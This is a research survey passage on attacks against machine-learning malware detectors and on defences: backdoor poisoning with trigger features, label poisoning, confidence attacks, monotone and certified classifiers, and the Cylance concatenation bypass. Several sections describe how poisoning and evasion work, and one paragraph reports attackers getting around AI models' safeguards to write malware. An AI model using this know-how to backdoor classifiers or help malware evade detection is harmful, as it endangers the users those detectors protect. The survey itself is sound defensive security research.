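*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who can upload files but can't choose their labels. The attacker uploads harmless programs modified to contain an unusual combination of feature values, called a trigger, and antivirus products correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these programs learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker can then add the trigger to malware, which the classifier is likely to let through.

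In one experiment, researchers added 6,000 files marked with a trigger, which used 8 of 2,351 features, to EMBER's 600,000 training files. Decision trees trained on this data detected less than 3% of the marked malware that they would otherwise have caught. Their accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

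This attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless training files. Only 17 features were easy to change without breaking a program. When the attacker was limited to these and had to design the trigger on a substitute model, the trees still detected about 55% of the malware carrying the trigger.

Later work studies how to make such attacks stronger or harder to notice. *RAMP* (2026) examines which harmless files an attacker should poison, and cites evidence that harmless files that resemble malware work better. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the choice of trigger values affects the attack's success and the chance that a filter removes the poisoned files. Severi and colleagues had already found that unusual combinations of trigger values can be powerful but are relatively easy to filter out.

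Attackers can also influence the labels. The altered apps that Lan and colleagues uploaded did nothing harmful, but had enough detections for most researchers to label them as malware. To avoid polluting public data, they simulated the next step, training detectors on about 33,000 apps and mislabelling some of the harmless ones. These are the averages over ten runs, using the features of the Drebin detector:

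| Classifier | TPR at 0.1% FPR, no poisoning | 1% of training apps poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |

The vendor could lower the threshold to keep the TPR up, but would get more false alarms. At a TPR of 95%, poisoning 10% of the training apps raised the neural network's FPR from 2.1% to 11.1%.

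The same method can damage the reputation of a single app. Lan and colleagues simulated slightly changed copies of TikTok, labelled as malware. With a threshold for an FPR of 1%, five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, made the linear classifier and the decision trees flag the real TikTok in every run. With a stricter threshold, for an FPR of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on either, because TikTok's score would have had to rise further to be flagged. However, a stricter threshold also makes it easier for malware to evade detection.

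They also tried a defence that looks for training apps whose labels disagree with those of similar apps. With 10% poisoning, it raised the neural network's TPR by about 20 points but lowered the decision trees' TPR by the same amount. On unpoisoned data, one version cut a random forest's TPR from 58.9% to 12.1%. The poisoned apps may have been hard to filter out because they resembled each other and all had the same wrong label.

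Vendors can also monitor the results of retraining. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) shows that operators can limit the damage poisoning does to a detector that keeps updating itself by watching its FPR and stopping the updates when the FPR rises too far. This could catch poisoning that causes many false alarms, but probably not a trigger that leaves results on ordinary files almost unchanged. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) found that lowering the detection threshold reduced the effect of poisoning, but lowering it too far caused false alarms.

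### Attacks on uncertainty measures

Some detectors send files with uncertain verdicts to an analyst, so an attacker may want to control how uncertain a verdict looks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) tests overconfidence attacks, which make unreliable verdicts look certain. It also describes underconfidence attacks, which make reliable verdicts look uncertain, but does not test them.

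An attacker can make confidence scores misleading without changing any verdicts. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes tiny changes to a neural network's inputs. The network's accuracy stays the same, but it becomes more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The attack also worked on averages of several networks and on a network designed to abstain.

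Confidence can also stay high when accuracy falls sharply. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested four language models on pages with planted text. Under attack, one model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence was still 83.4%. All four models had calibration errors below 4% without the attack, so a model can be well calibrated on ordinary inputs and still be overconfident under attack.

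*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied malware classifiers combined with drift detectors, which look for files unlike the training data. In most experiments, analysts reviewed the 500 most unusual files from a month's data, which contained about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the training files and had to get malware past both the classifier and this review.

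Larger changes to the features generally made the classifier easier to evade. On the Windows data, the success rate against the classifier alone rose from 78% to 100%. But when CADE chose the files for review, larger changes could make the whole attack less successful, because heavily modified malware ended up far from the centre of either class and CADE classed it as unusual. Transcendent was easier to evade with large changes, because it rates a file far on the harmless side of the boundary as typical, even if no real harmless program resembles that file.

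Adding more poisoned files to the training data could backfire in a similar way, because CADE's network sometimes placed marked malware further from the centre of the harmless class, making analysts more likely to review it. These experiments changed lists of features rather than working programs, but the results suggest that a second detector with a different design can make an attack harder.

An underconfidence attack could instead overwhelm the analysts. Herzog and colleagues set each month's abstention threshold at the 2,400th-highest uncertainty score of the previous six months, so that the detector refers about 400 files a month to analysts. If an attacker submitted 1,200 files with very high uncertainty scores in one month, they would fill half of the 2,400 places. The threshold would rise, and the detector would refer only about 200 ordinary files a month until the attacker's files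 were more than six months old. Herzog and colleagues did not test such an attack. Limiting how many files from one source can affect the threshold would make it harder.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) aims for guarantees against both kinds of attack. It covers classifiers that return every label they can't rule out, so a doubtful file gets both "malicious" and "harmless". An attacker can create false certainty by removing one of these labels, or false doubt by adding a label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes another defence, training a model on examples designed to distort its confidence. Analysts can also review a random sample of confident verdicts, since making a file's verdict look certain doesn't keep the file out of that sample.

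## Making the classifier harder to evade

The most direct defence against modified malware is to train on it, which researchers call adversarial training. A vendor attacks its own classifier, labels the files it missed as malicious and retrains it on them and the ordinary files. This works with almost any classifier and doesn't slow down scanning, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular file.

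Early results were mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) retrained neural networks on 20, 100 or 250 modified malicious samples. This could make the networks harder to fool, but for some of them, adding more samples pushed the misclassification rate back up, to as much as 79%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

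### Training on one attack and facing another

A classifier can learn to recognise the traces of one attack and still miss malware modified by another. Tests often fail to reveal this weakness. For example, Rullo points out that EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on modified malware, was tested with the same attacks that had produced its training files.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested defences against attacks they had not trained on. Its detector turns Windows programs into images and retrains every month, using a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. The paper attacked it in two ways:

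- A white-box attack slightly changes the brightness of every pixel, by at most 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. It alters only the image, so there may be no working program that matches the result.
- MalGuise, a black-box attack, sees only the detector's scores. It produces working programs by rerouting some of their function calls through added code that has no effect.

The paper compared the undefended detector with eight defended versions. Some trained on modified copies of the new files only, and others on modified copies of the older files too. For the older images, there were two ways to choose the pixel changes: to cause as many errors as possible, or to shift the detector's predictions as far as possible. The table gives averages over five months and three FPRs (0.5%, 1% and 2%), with the pixel attack at its stronger setting:

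| Modified files in training | Pixel attack success | MalGuise success | TPR without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes, new files | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| Small pixel changes, all files (errors) | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Small pixel changes, all files (shifts) | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| Large pixel changes, new files | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
| Large pixel changes, all files (errors) | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
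| Large pixel changes, all files (shifts) | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
| MalGuise, new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, all files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on pixel changes did little or nothing against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise files did nothing against pixel changes. The pixel attacks change the whole image slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places a lot. Training on small pixel changes reduced the success rate of equally small changes to as little as 3.2%, but larger pixel changes still succeeded at least 76% of the time.

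The version in the last row has the lowest MalGuise success rate, but it is a poor choice. If the success rates hold for all the malware each version detects, it would catch about 30% of malware under a MalGuise attack, compared with 61% for the undefended detector and 66% for the version trained only on new MalGuise files. It also took 18.4 hours to prepare each month, compared with 0.76 hours for the version in the row above.

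The detection threshold also affected how often attacks succeeded. Among the versions trained on pixel changes, small pixel changes evaded the weakest one 40% of the time when the threshold was set for an FPR of 0.5%, and 18% of the time at 2%. The set of attacked files differed between the two FPRs, which may explain part of the gap.

A vendor could run two models, each trained on a different attack, and flag a file if either model detects it. The paper suggests this but does not test it. An attacker would have to fool both models, but the combined false positive rate could be up to twice that of one model.

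Training on more varied files may help a classifier resist attacks it was not trained on. McFadden and colleagues found that classifiers trained on their attack's varied output also resisted a second, unseen attack. In *PhantomCall*, however, the attack still succeeded 26–83% of the time after fine-tuning on modified files. A set of structural rules in the same paper caught every modified file but also flagged 9.5–17.4% of harmless ones.

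### Classifiers that ignore evidence of harmlessness

With a monotone classifier, an attacker can't lower a file's score by adding to it, though this guarantee covers only additions. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative.

Suppose an ordinary linear classifier starts every program at −3. It adds 5 if the program reads saved passwords and 3 if it contacts a server, and it subtracts 3 each for help pages, a settings window and a licence agreement. A piece of spyware has the first two traits, so its sum is 5. A password manager has all five and a sum of −4. A monotone version of the classifier could keep the positive weights and set the others to zero:

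| Program | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Spyware with the three harmless-looking traits added | 0.018 | 0.993 |
| Password manager | 0.018 | 0.993 |

The monotone classifier still detects the disguised spyware, but it also flags the password manager. The password manager has every trait the original spyware has, so no monotone classifier, whatever its weights, can give it a lower score than the original spyware.

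In 2018 Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on yes-or-no features of Windows programs. According to *More Is Never Less*, their detection rate fell by about 13%, which they regarded as the cost of security. The same paper measured this cost for several Android detectors on the Hypercube dataset, with 400 new labels a month. Its strongest attacker knew each detector's weights and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one:

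| Design | Ordinary F1 | Ordinary version evaded | Monotone F1 | Monotone version evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets, the paper's own design, lost the smallest share of its F1. It first uses a language model to turn the text of each feature into numbers, so it can also use features that first appeared after training. A small network then rates each feature on 200 scales, and the detector keeps only the highest rating on each scale. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maxima with no negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower the score either. Only the weights in this last step have to be non-negative, so the network can learn complicated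 ratings. DeepDrebin adds its features together at the start, so all its weights have to be non-negative.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or hide content, and *More Is Never Less* leaves them out. If the spyware's author encrypts the password-reading code so that static analysis can't find it, the monotone classifier's sum in the example falls from 5 to 0 and its score falls to 0.5. The 2019 competition described earlier did not limit participants to adding content, and the winners evaded even the version of MalConv designed to consider only evidence of malice.

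### When additions lower a feature

An attacker who only adds content to a file can still lower the values of some features. Many classifiers use histograms, which record the share of a file's bytes or characters that have each value. Adding text without the letter "e" lowers the share of "e", so a classifier that treats a high share as suspicious will give the file a lower score.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state what a guarantee requires. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, and let f be the classifier. If no change available to the attacker can lower any feature, and f never decreases when a feature rises, then

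f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P))

for every program P′ that the attacker can make from P. The features have to be monotone as well as the classifier.

Their experiments show how much the features matter. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files and counted the share of files that resisted all of them:

| Features | Boosted trees | AUC | Files that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, including histograms | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
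| EMBER, including histograms | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 features that are hard to lower | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 features that are hard to lower | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, making the trees monotone reduced the AUC without making them more robust. With the 40 features, which include the number of sections in a file, ordinary trees were almost as robust as monotone ones. Making these trees monotone stopped the attacks on the last two of the 200 files but lowered the AUC by 16 points. The monotonicity guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they can't lower any of the 40 features.

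Attackers can also replace content, for example by changing a call to CreateFile into a call to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls then falls by 1 and the count of CreateFileEx calls rises by 1. Neither count is reliable on its own, but their sum doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues designed a network called ERDALT to find combinations that stay the same, like this sum, from examples of files before and after an attack.

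ERDALT calculates the change in features, δ, that each example modification causes. Its first layer, L, learns combinations of features for which L(δ) is never negative, and a monotone network turns these into a score, which means none of these modifications can lower the score. Because L is linear, L(δ₁ + δ₂) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂), so a series of them can't lower it either. This guarantee holds only if a given modification changes the features in the same way in every program and the training examples include every modification an attacker can make, so a new kind of replacement could still evade detection.

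ERDALT resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files and had an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 82.0% and 91.6% for an ordinary neural network. Some attacks on ERDALT still succeeded, so its guarantee was evidently incomplete.

### Voting on altered copies

Randomised smoothing can protect against a limited number of changes to a file, including removals and replacements as well as additions. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of the file, classifies each one and takes a vote.

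Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) applied this to MalConv in *RS-Del*. In one setting, each copy of a file loses 99.5% of its bytes at random. They trained MalConv on such copies, then classified each test file by a majority vote over 1,000 copies of it. This was right for 96.5% of test files, compared with 98.9% for ordinary MalConv. Each copy keeps a different random set of bytes, so together the 1,000 copies include almost the whole file.

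Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. Each copy deletes any given byte with probability p, so the chance that it deletes all r replaced bytes is p^r. Such a copy is identical to a copy of the original file with the same deletions, and it gets the same vote. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. If a share μ of the original copies counted as malicious, at least

μ − (1 − p^r)

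still do after the attack. As long as this is at least one half, the verdict stands. Solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of changes that the verdict is sure to survive:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

If p is 0.995, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes and a 90% majority gives 101. Huang and colleagues proved that the formula also covers inserted and deleted bytes. Unlike an ordinary score, the vote gives a minimum amount of change that a detection can survive. In practice, the detector has to estimate the vote share μ from a sample of copies, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

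Smoothing makes the classifier miss more malware. At an FPR of 0.5%, ordinary MalConv missed 1.8% of the malware and the smoothed version missed 6.8%. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes increased the median radius from 137 to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, from VirusTotal, achieving a radius of only 68 bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. Smoothing also takes far more computing time. With 95% of bytes deleted, certifying the first test set took 65 hours, while ordinary MalConv classified it in five minutes.

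Vendors care more about missed malware than about attacks that make harmless files look malicious, so they can lower the number of votes needed for a malicious verdict. Lowering it to 5% of the votes raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and reduced the radius for harmless files to 10 bytes. Huang and colleagues kept the false positive rate at 0.5% by raising the score MalConv needed to classify each copy as malicious, and the share of missed malware hardly changed.

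### Certificates and real attacks

A change of 137 bytes can matter. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of signature rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But most attacks that work on MalConv change far more than that. The table compares ordinary and smoothed MalConv on the two datasets, with 97% of bytes deleted and a median radius of 22 bytes:

| Part of the file changed | Median change | First dataset: ordinary → smoothed | VirusTotal files: ordinary → smoothed |
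|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| Old DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Location of code | 17 KB | 74% → 57% | 94% → 75% |
| Unused space | 35 KB | 58% → 85% | 96% → 44% |
| Added harmless content | 2.1 MB | 99% → 54% | 76% → 100% |

Attacks that changed few enough bytes to be covered by a 137-byte certificate hardly ever worked even on ordinary MalConv. The attacks that did work changed thousands or millions of bytes, and smoothing sometimes made them more successful. Changes to malware have no natural size limit because victims don't inspect a program's bytes, whereas an altered photograph has to look right to people. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the file's length, which improves the balance between accuracy and certified radius, but its certificates still cover only a bounded number of edits.

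Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, smooth a file's features instead of its bytes. They divide 2,381 features into groups of about 50, set some groups to zero, add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features and take a vote over 50 such copies. The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the majority's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In their example, 90 of 100 copies count as malicious. This gives a p of about 0.78 and, with a σ of 0.3, a radius of about 0.23.

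The radius limits the total change in the features, measured as a straight-line distance. If file size is in bytes, adding one byte changes that feature by 1, which is already outside the radius. The certificate is also doubtful because its formula, which comes from work on images, assumes normally distributed noise on every input value. Giri and colleagues leave most features without noise, so the proof does not cover their method as described.

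Their tests are also weak evidence of robustness. Rewriting programs with a tool that preserves their behavior barely affected even the undefended classifier, which still caught 99.80% of the malware. The smoothed classifier caught 99.86%. The gap widened only when they also added noise to the features. With noise in 10% of the feature groups, the undefended classifier caught 94.8% of the malware and the smoothed one 99.9%. With noise in 40%, they caught 84.1% and 99.6%. The noise resembled the alterations in the smoothed classifier's training data, and they had not chosen it to evade detection.

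### Does robustness have to cost detection?

If an attacker can add content to a malicious program until its features are identical to those of a harmless one, any classifier that uses only these features gives both programs the same score. The classifier must then either miss the disguised malware or flag the harmless program, however it was trained.

How often this happens depends on how many features the detector uses. *More Is Never Less* reports that with 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps can be matched to a harmless app that has every one of their visible features. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector uses every feature it can extract. More features can also give an attacker more ways to alter an app, but adding features can't lower the app's maliciousness score in a monotone classifier.

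In other cases, how much accuracy is lost by making a detector robust depends on the method. Gimenez and colleagues proved that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier with suitably processed features. So if an accurate and robust detector exists, a monotone one can match it, but the proof doesn't show how to find the right features.

In several experiments, adversarial training caused little or no loss in detection performance. Training on new MalGuise files reduced the TPR only from 70.3% to 70.0%. Gimenez and colleagues used adversarial training to raise a random forest's AUC from 96.2% to 97.6%, and about 95% of attacks on their adversarially trained models failed. But the higher AUC doesn't rule out a loss at the low FPRs that vendors need. McFadden and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered F1 at first but slightly improved most classifiers' performance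 on later apps.

Other defences weakened detection. Training on large pixel changes lowered the TPR by 10 to 13 points, and adding adversarial training to ERDALT stopped every attack but reduced its AUC from 93.0% to 85.5%. Similarly, Ponte and colleagues found that filtering out files early in layered products saves computing but weakens robustness.

Whether a defence justifies a lower F1 depends partly on what share of malware attackers modify to evade the detector. *More Is Never Less* also tested what happens when attackers modify every malicious app and the detectors retrain on some of the modified apps. The F1 of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4%. If F1 falls in proportion to the share of malware that attackers modify, the ordinary version has the higher F1 until that share reaches about 85%. When attackers also made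 the detector confident enough that their apps avoided review by analysts, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3%, which lowers this threshold to about 55%. Without retraining on modified apps, the threshold would be much lower, since the attack got 96.5% of detected malware past the ordinary version.

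## Deployed products and real attackers

Most of the experiments described so far attacked a classifier on its own. A product combines its classifier with lists of known files, hand-written rules, behaviour monitoring and often human analysts. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* calls the three models in the 2019 contest "naked" because they had no such lists, and warns that none was fit for production. The organisers had also adjusted the thresholds so that the models detected every malicious file in the contest, which gave the two neural networks false positive rates above 50%. Evading such a model shows that a product's classifier may be weak, but the risk to customers depends on how much the product relies on that classifier.

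### How layers combine

The lists and the classifier work before a program runs. Behaviour monitoring on the user's computer can observe a packed program after it has unpacked itself, but by then the program is running and may have done damage. Human analysts can find out things that no scanner records, such as whether a company ordered an odd-looking tool, but they have time for only a few files.

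The benefit also depends on how the product combines the verdicts. Suppose that three detectors each miss 10% of malware and flag 0.1% of harmless files, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Flag a file if any of the three detects it | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Flag a file if at least two detect it | 2.8% | 0.0003% |
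| Flag a file if any detects it, unless it counts as trusted | 5.1% | at most 0.3% |

In the last row, the product exempts trusted software from all three detectors, but the exemption wrongly covers 5% of malware. The product therefore misses at least 5% of malware, however good its detectors are.

Vendors need to exempt some files from detection because false alarms on popular software are so harmful. An allowlist of exact hashes is hard to abuse, but trusting every file that resembles a known program or carries a company's digital signature is riskier.

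Other layers of defence can catch malware that carries a trusted signature. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe app whose installer was signed with a certificate that the issuer later revoked. The signature initially suppressed static detection. But software from this signer was uncommon on customers' computers, and the file's bytes were almost perfectly random, a sign of packing or encryption. A cloud sandbox's verdict then triggered the block. The installer reached more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 says it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

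### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, evaded CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that its maker advertised as driven by AI. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product's neural network used about 7,000 features to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Detectors usually give higher scores to more malicious files, but here an attacker wanted a high score.

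The researchers added text from a popular harmless program to malware without changing the malicious code. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), this raised the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that crippled hospitals in 2017, from −1,000 to 545. A score of −1,000 is the lowest possible and indicates the highest confidence that a file is malicious. The average score of 384 other malicious files rose from −920 to 630, and about 84% of them evaded detection.

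CylancePROTECT also had a mechanism for trusted software. After the network scored a file, this mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known groups of programs and could overrule the score if the file was similar enough to one of them. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* attributed the network's bias to this exemption. In Skylight Cyber's own account, the exemption played a smaller role. The researchers considered imitating an exempted program but judged this unlikely to work, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were extremely hard to change.

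The researchers reasoned that an exempted program had probably caused false alarms, and that Cylance might later have retrained the network to accept it. That would have biased the network towards any file with similar contents. They tested this guess with one of the exempted programs, and the malware got past the network's ordinary score without the exemption. They could not confirm how the bias had arisen.

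They also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing stopped it. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also had signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence. If so, the signatures and rules couldn't correct the AI's mistakes.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied three days after the disclosure that the bypass was not universal and affected only one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company announced three changes:

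- The part of the product that extracts features now checks for tampering.
- The model detects when some features have a disproportionate influence.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to manipulate.

It also pointed to the product's separate controls on memory, scripts and devices, though it is unclear whether these were on during the researchers' test.

The most neutral assessment is the CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to block the text used in the attack and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still tamper with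 the remaining features. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but it could not check Cylance's statement that the business edition had been fixed.

A complete fix could be difficult because the bias probably had a purpose. Adi Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, told Vice that Cylance had been getting false alarms on this kind of program, so retraining the network without bringing them back would not be simple. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy also said that the effect of such a bypass depends on how much weight a product gives its AI model. The researchers tested no other vendor's product.

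### Research models and commercial products

A dataset published in May 2026 allows a broader comparison. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five attack tools on two collections of Windows malware. They kept at most one modified version of each file, normally the one with the lowest score from EMBER, a set of decision trees trained on files from 2018. These are the results against that classifier:

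| Collection | Original files | Detected before modification | Share of these that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by family | 44,607 | 18,750 (42%) | 98.4% |
| Sorted by type | 34,327 | 25,204 (73%) | 92.2% |

Researchers scanned modified files with the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal. Some products missed many of the files, but most of the ten leading products resisted the modifications well. Attacks tuned to evade EMBER seldom worked on the leading products.

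The newer EMBER2024 classifier, also a research model, was hard to evade too. It detected 97.6% of the original files in the family collection, compared with 42% for the older classifier. The gap between research models and products may therefore be partly due to the age of the research models.

The comparison also favours the products because Košťál and Jureček chose files for their low EMBER scores, not for their ability to evade other detectors. But products on VirusTotal may run without the cloud analysis that customers get, which would make them look weaker than they are. Nobody checked that the modified files still worked, so some of those that evaded detection may be broken programs.

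The detection threshold is also uncertain. Košťál and Jureček used 0.871, which reportedly keeps the FPR below 0.1% for an earlier model trained on files from 2017. They did not recheck the FPR for the 2018 model and acknowledge that it may differ. If 0.871 is too high for that model, this would help explain why it missed so many of the original files and would also make evasion look easier.

Changes that help a file evade one classifier can make another classifier more likely to detect it. In the family collection, EMBER detected 3,001 modified files whose originals it had missed, and all but one of them came from a tool tuned to a different classifier. In the type collection, modification tended to lower the scores of the most confidently detected files less than those of other files.

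Commercial products can still be vulnerable to a better attack. Košťál and Jureček cite the designers of one of their five tools, who reported success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. Another of the five tools had success rates of only 17% and 15% against the same products.

Evasive files can also do harm later if a vendor trains on them with the wrong labels. Košťál and Jureček trained new classifiers on the family collection, with and without some of the modified malware. Without it, 26.1% of the modified files evaded detection. When mislabelled modified files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% evaded detection, while F1 on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. Adding the same kind of files with correct labels generally made evasion harder.

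### What real attackers do

Many research attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the score. Computing them requires a model's weights. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients" after failing to identify anyone who had used them in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

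Both of these papers are about systems that look for attacks in network traffic, and outsiders usually can't query such systems. Antivirus software is more exposed, because anyone can buy a copy and study it. The researchers who evaluated CylancePROTECT used no gradients, said they were not AI experts, and needed about a week. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that an attacker could also try random changes and keep the best. Investigators can't tell from the finished file how its author chose the changes, so they might not notice if somebody did use gradients.

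Researchers have more recently studied what attackers gain from AI. Unit 42 collected 405 files with any link to AI, from ransomware partly written by a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 raised alerts. Most of the others were demonstrations, files used to test security products, or ordinary malware that imitated AI brands. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves, so existing defences still work.

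That is good evidence that few of these particular files reached the company's customers. It is much weaker evidence about attacks in general, for several reasons:

- The 3% is a share of a collection, not of attacks. One of the 12 files was the fake recipe app, which alone caused more than 9,600 alerts. Adding another 400 unused demonstrations to the collection would halve the percentage without making anyone safer.
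- The search used exact hashes, so it would have missed a copy with one changed byte. The developers of FunkSec, the ransomware behind most of the 12 files, built at least seven versions in six days, and there may well have been others.
- The collection contains only files that somebody had already linked to both AI and malware. A program that every product mistook for harmless would probably not be in it, so the alerts on all 12 files don't amount to a TPR of 100%.
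- The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, but the report appeared in August 2026. They can't show what attackers have done with later models.

The records also cover only one vendor's customers, and the vendor has an interest in reporting that its products work. The study does not measure evasion of machine-learning detection either, because a program written with AI has not necessarily been modified to lower its score.

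Other vendors' figures are less reassuring. The security company Arctic Wolf found that 39% of the AI-assisted malware it analysed went undetected by signature-based antivirus products at the time of collection, though a classifier or behaviour monitor might still have caught those samples. The company linked only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to known attackers or targeted attacks.

Counting real cases also takes human judgement. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that staff had tagged as involving AI. Only 34 were genuine uses of AI by attackers. Analysts found four more cases that the tags had missed, including one where an attacker used an AI coding tool to help evade detection.

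Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* describes logs, left behind by attackers, of their requests to AI models. It says the attackers got around the models' safeguards to write malware and look for software flaws, though novices often ended up with buggy programs. Such logs reveal intentions and failed attempts that an antivirus alert can't, but they cover only attackers careless enough to leave them.

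### Language models as a further layer

Defenders use language models too, to read code or sandbox reports and judge whether a program is malicious. *Trident*, described earlier, combines Gemini 3 with decision trees and behavioural rules. In a test on 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs, Gemini on its own caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs.

One of these false alarms was for a signed program that Gemini considered suspicious because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers turned this suspicion into a rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs, where it matched 158. They could therefore discard the rule before it caused any false alarms, whereas a language model's one-off opinion is harder to check in advance.

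*Trident* uses Gemini only when the trees and the rules disagree. The trees' score must normally reach 0.983 for a file to count as malicious. If the rules are undecided and Gemini disagrees with the trees, this threshold rises to 0.99 when Gemini classifies the file as harmless and falls to 0.5 when it classifies the file as malicious. A file that scores 0.7 can therefore count as malware while one that scores 0.985 passes. Such ties decided 1.2% of the verdicts.

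The combined system missed 3.6% of the malware. If the errors of the trees, the rules and Gemini had been independent, a majority vote would have missed only about 0.8%. Their errors probably overlap because the rules and Gemini depend on the same sandbox reports, so a program that does nothing in the sandbox can get past both. If the trees also classify it as harmless, the system never runs Gemini.

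The test malware dates from 2019 and 2020, so it might also have been in Gemini's training data. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from malware that first appeared in 2026, after Gemini's training data ended, and tested them on 589 other files from that year. The new rules detected 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% on the older files, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

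### Text written to derail the analysis

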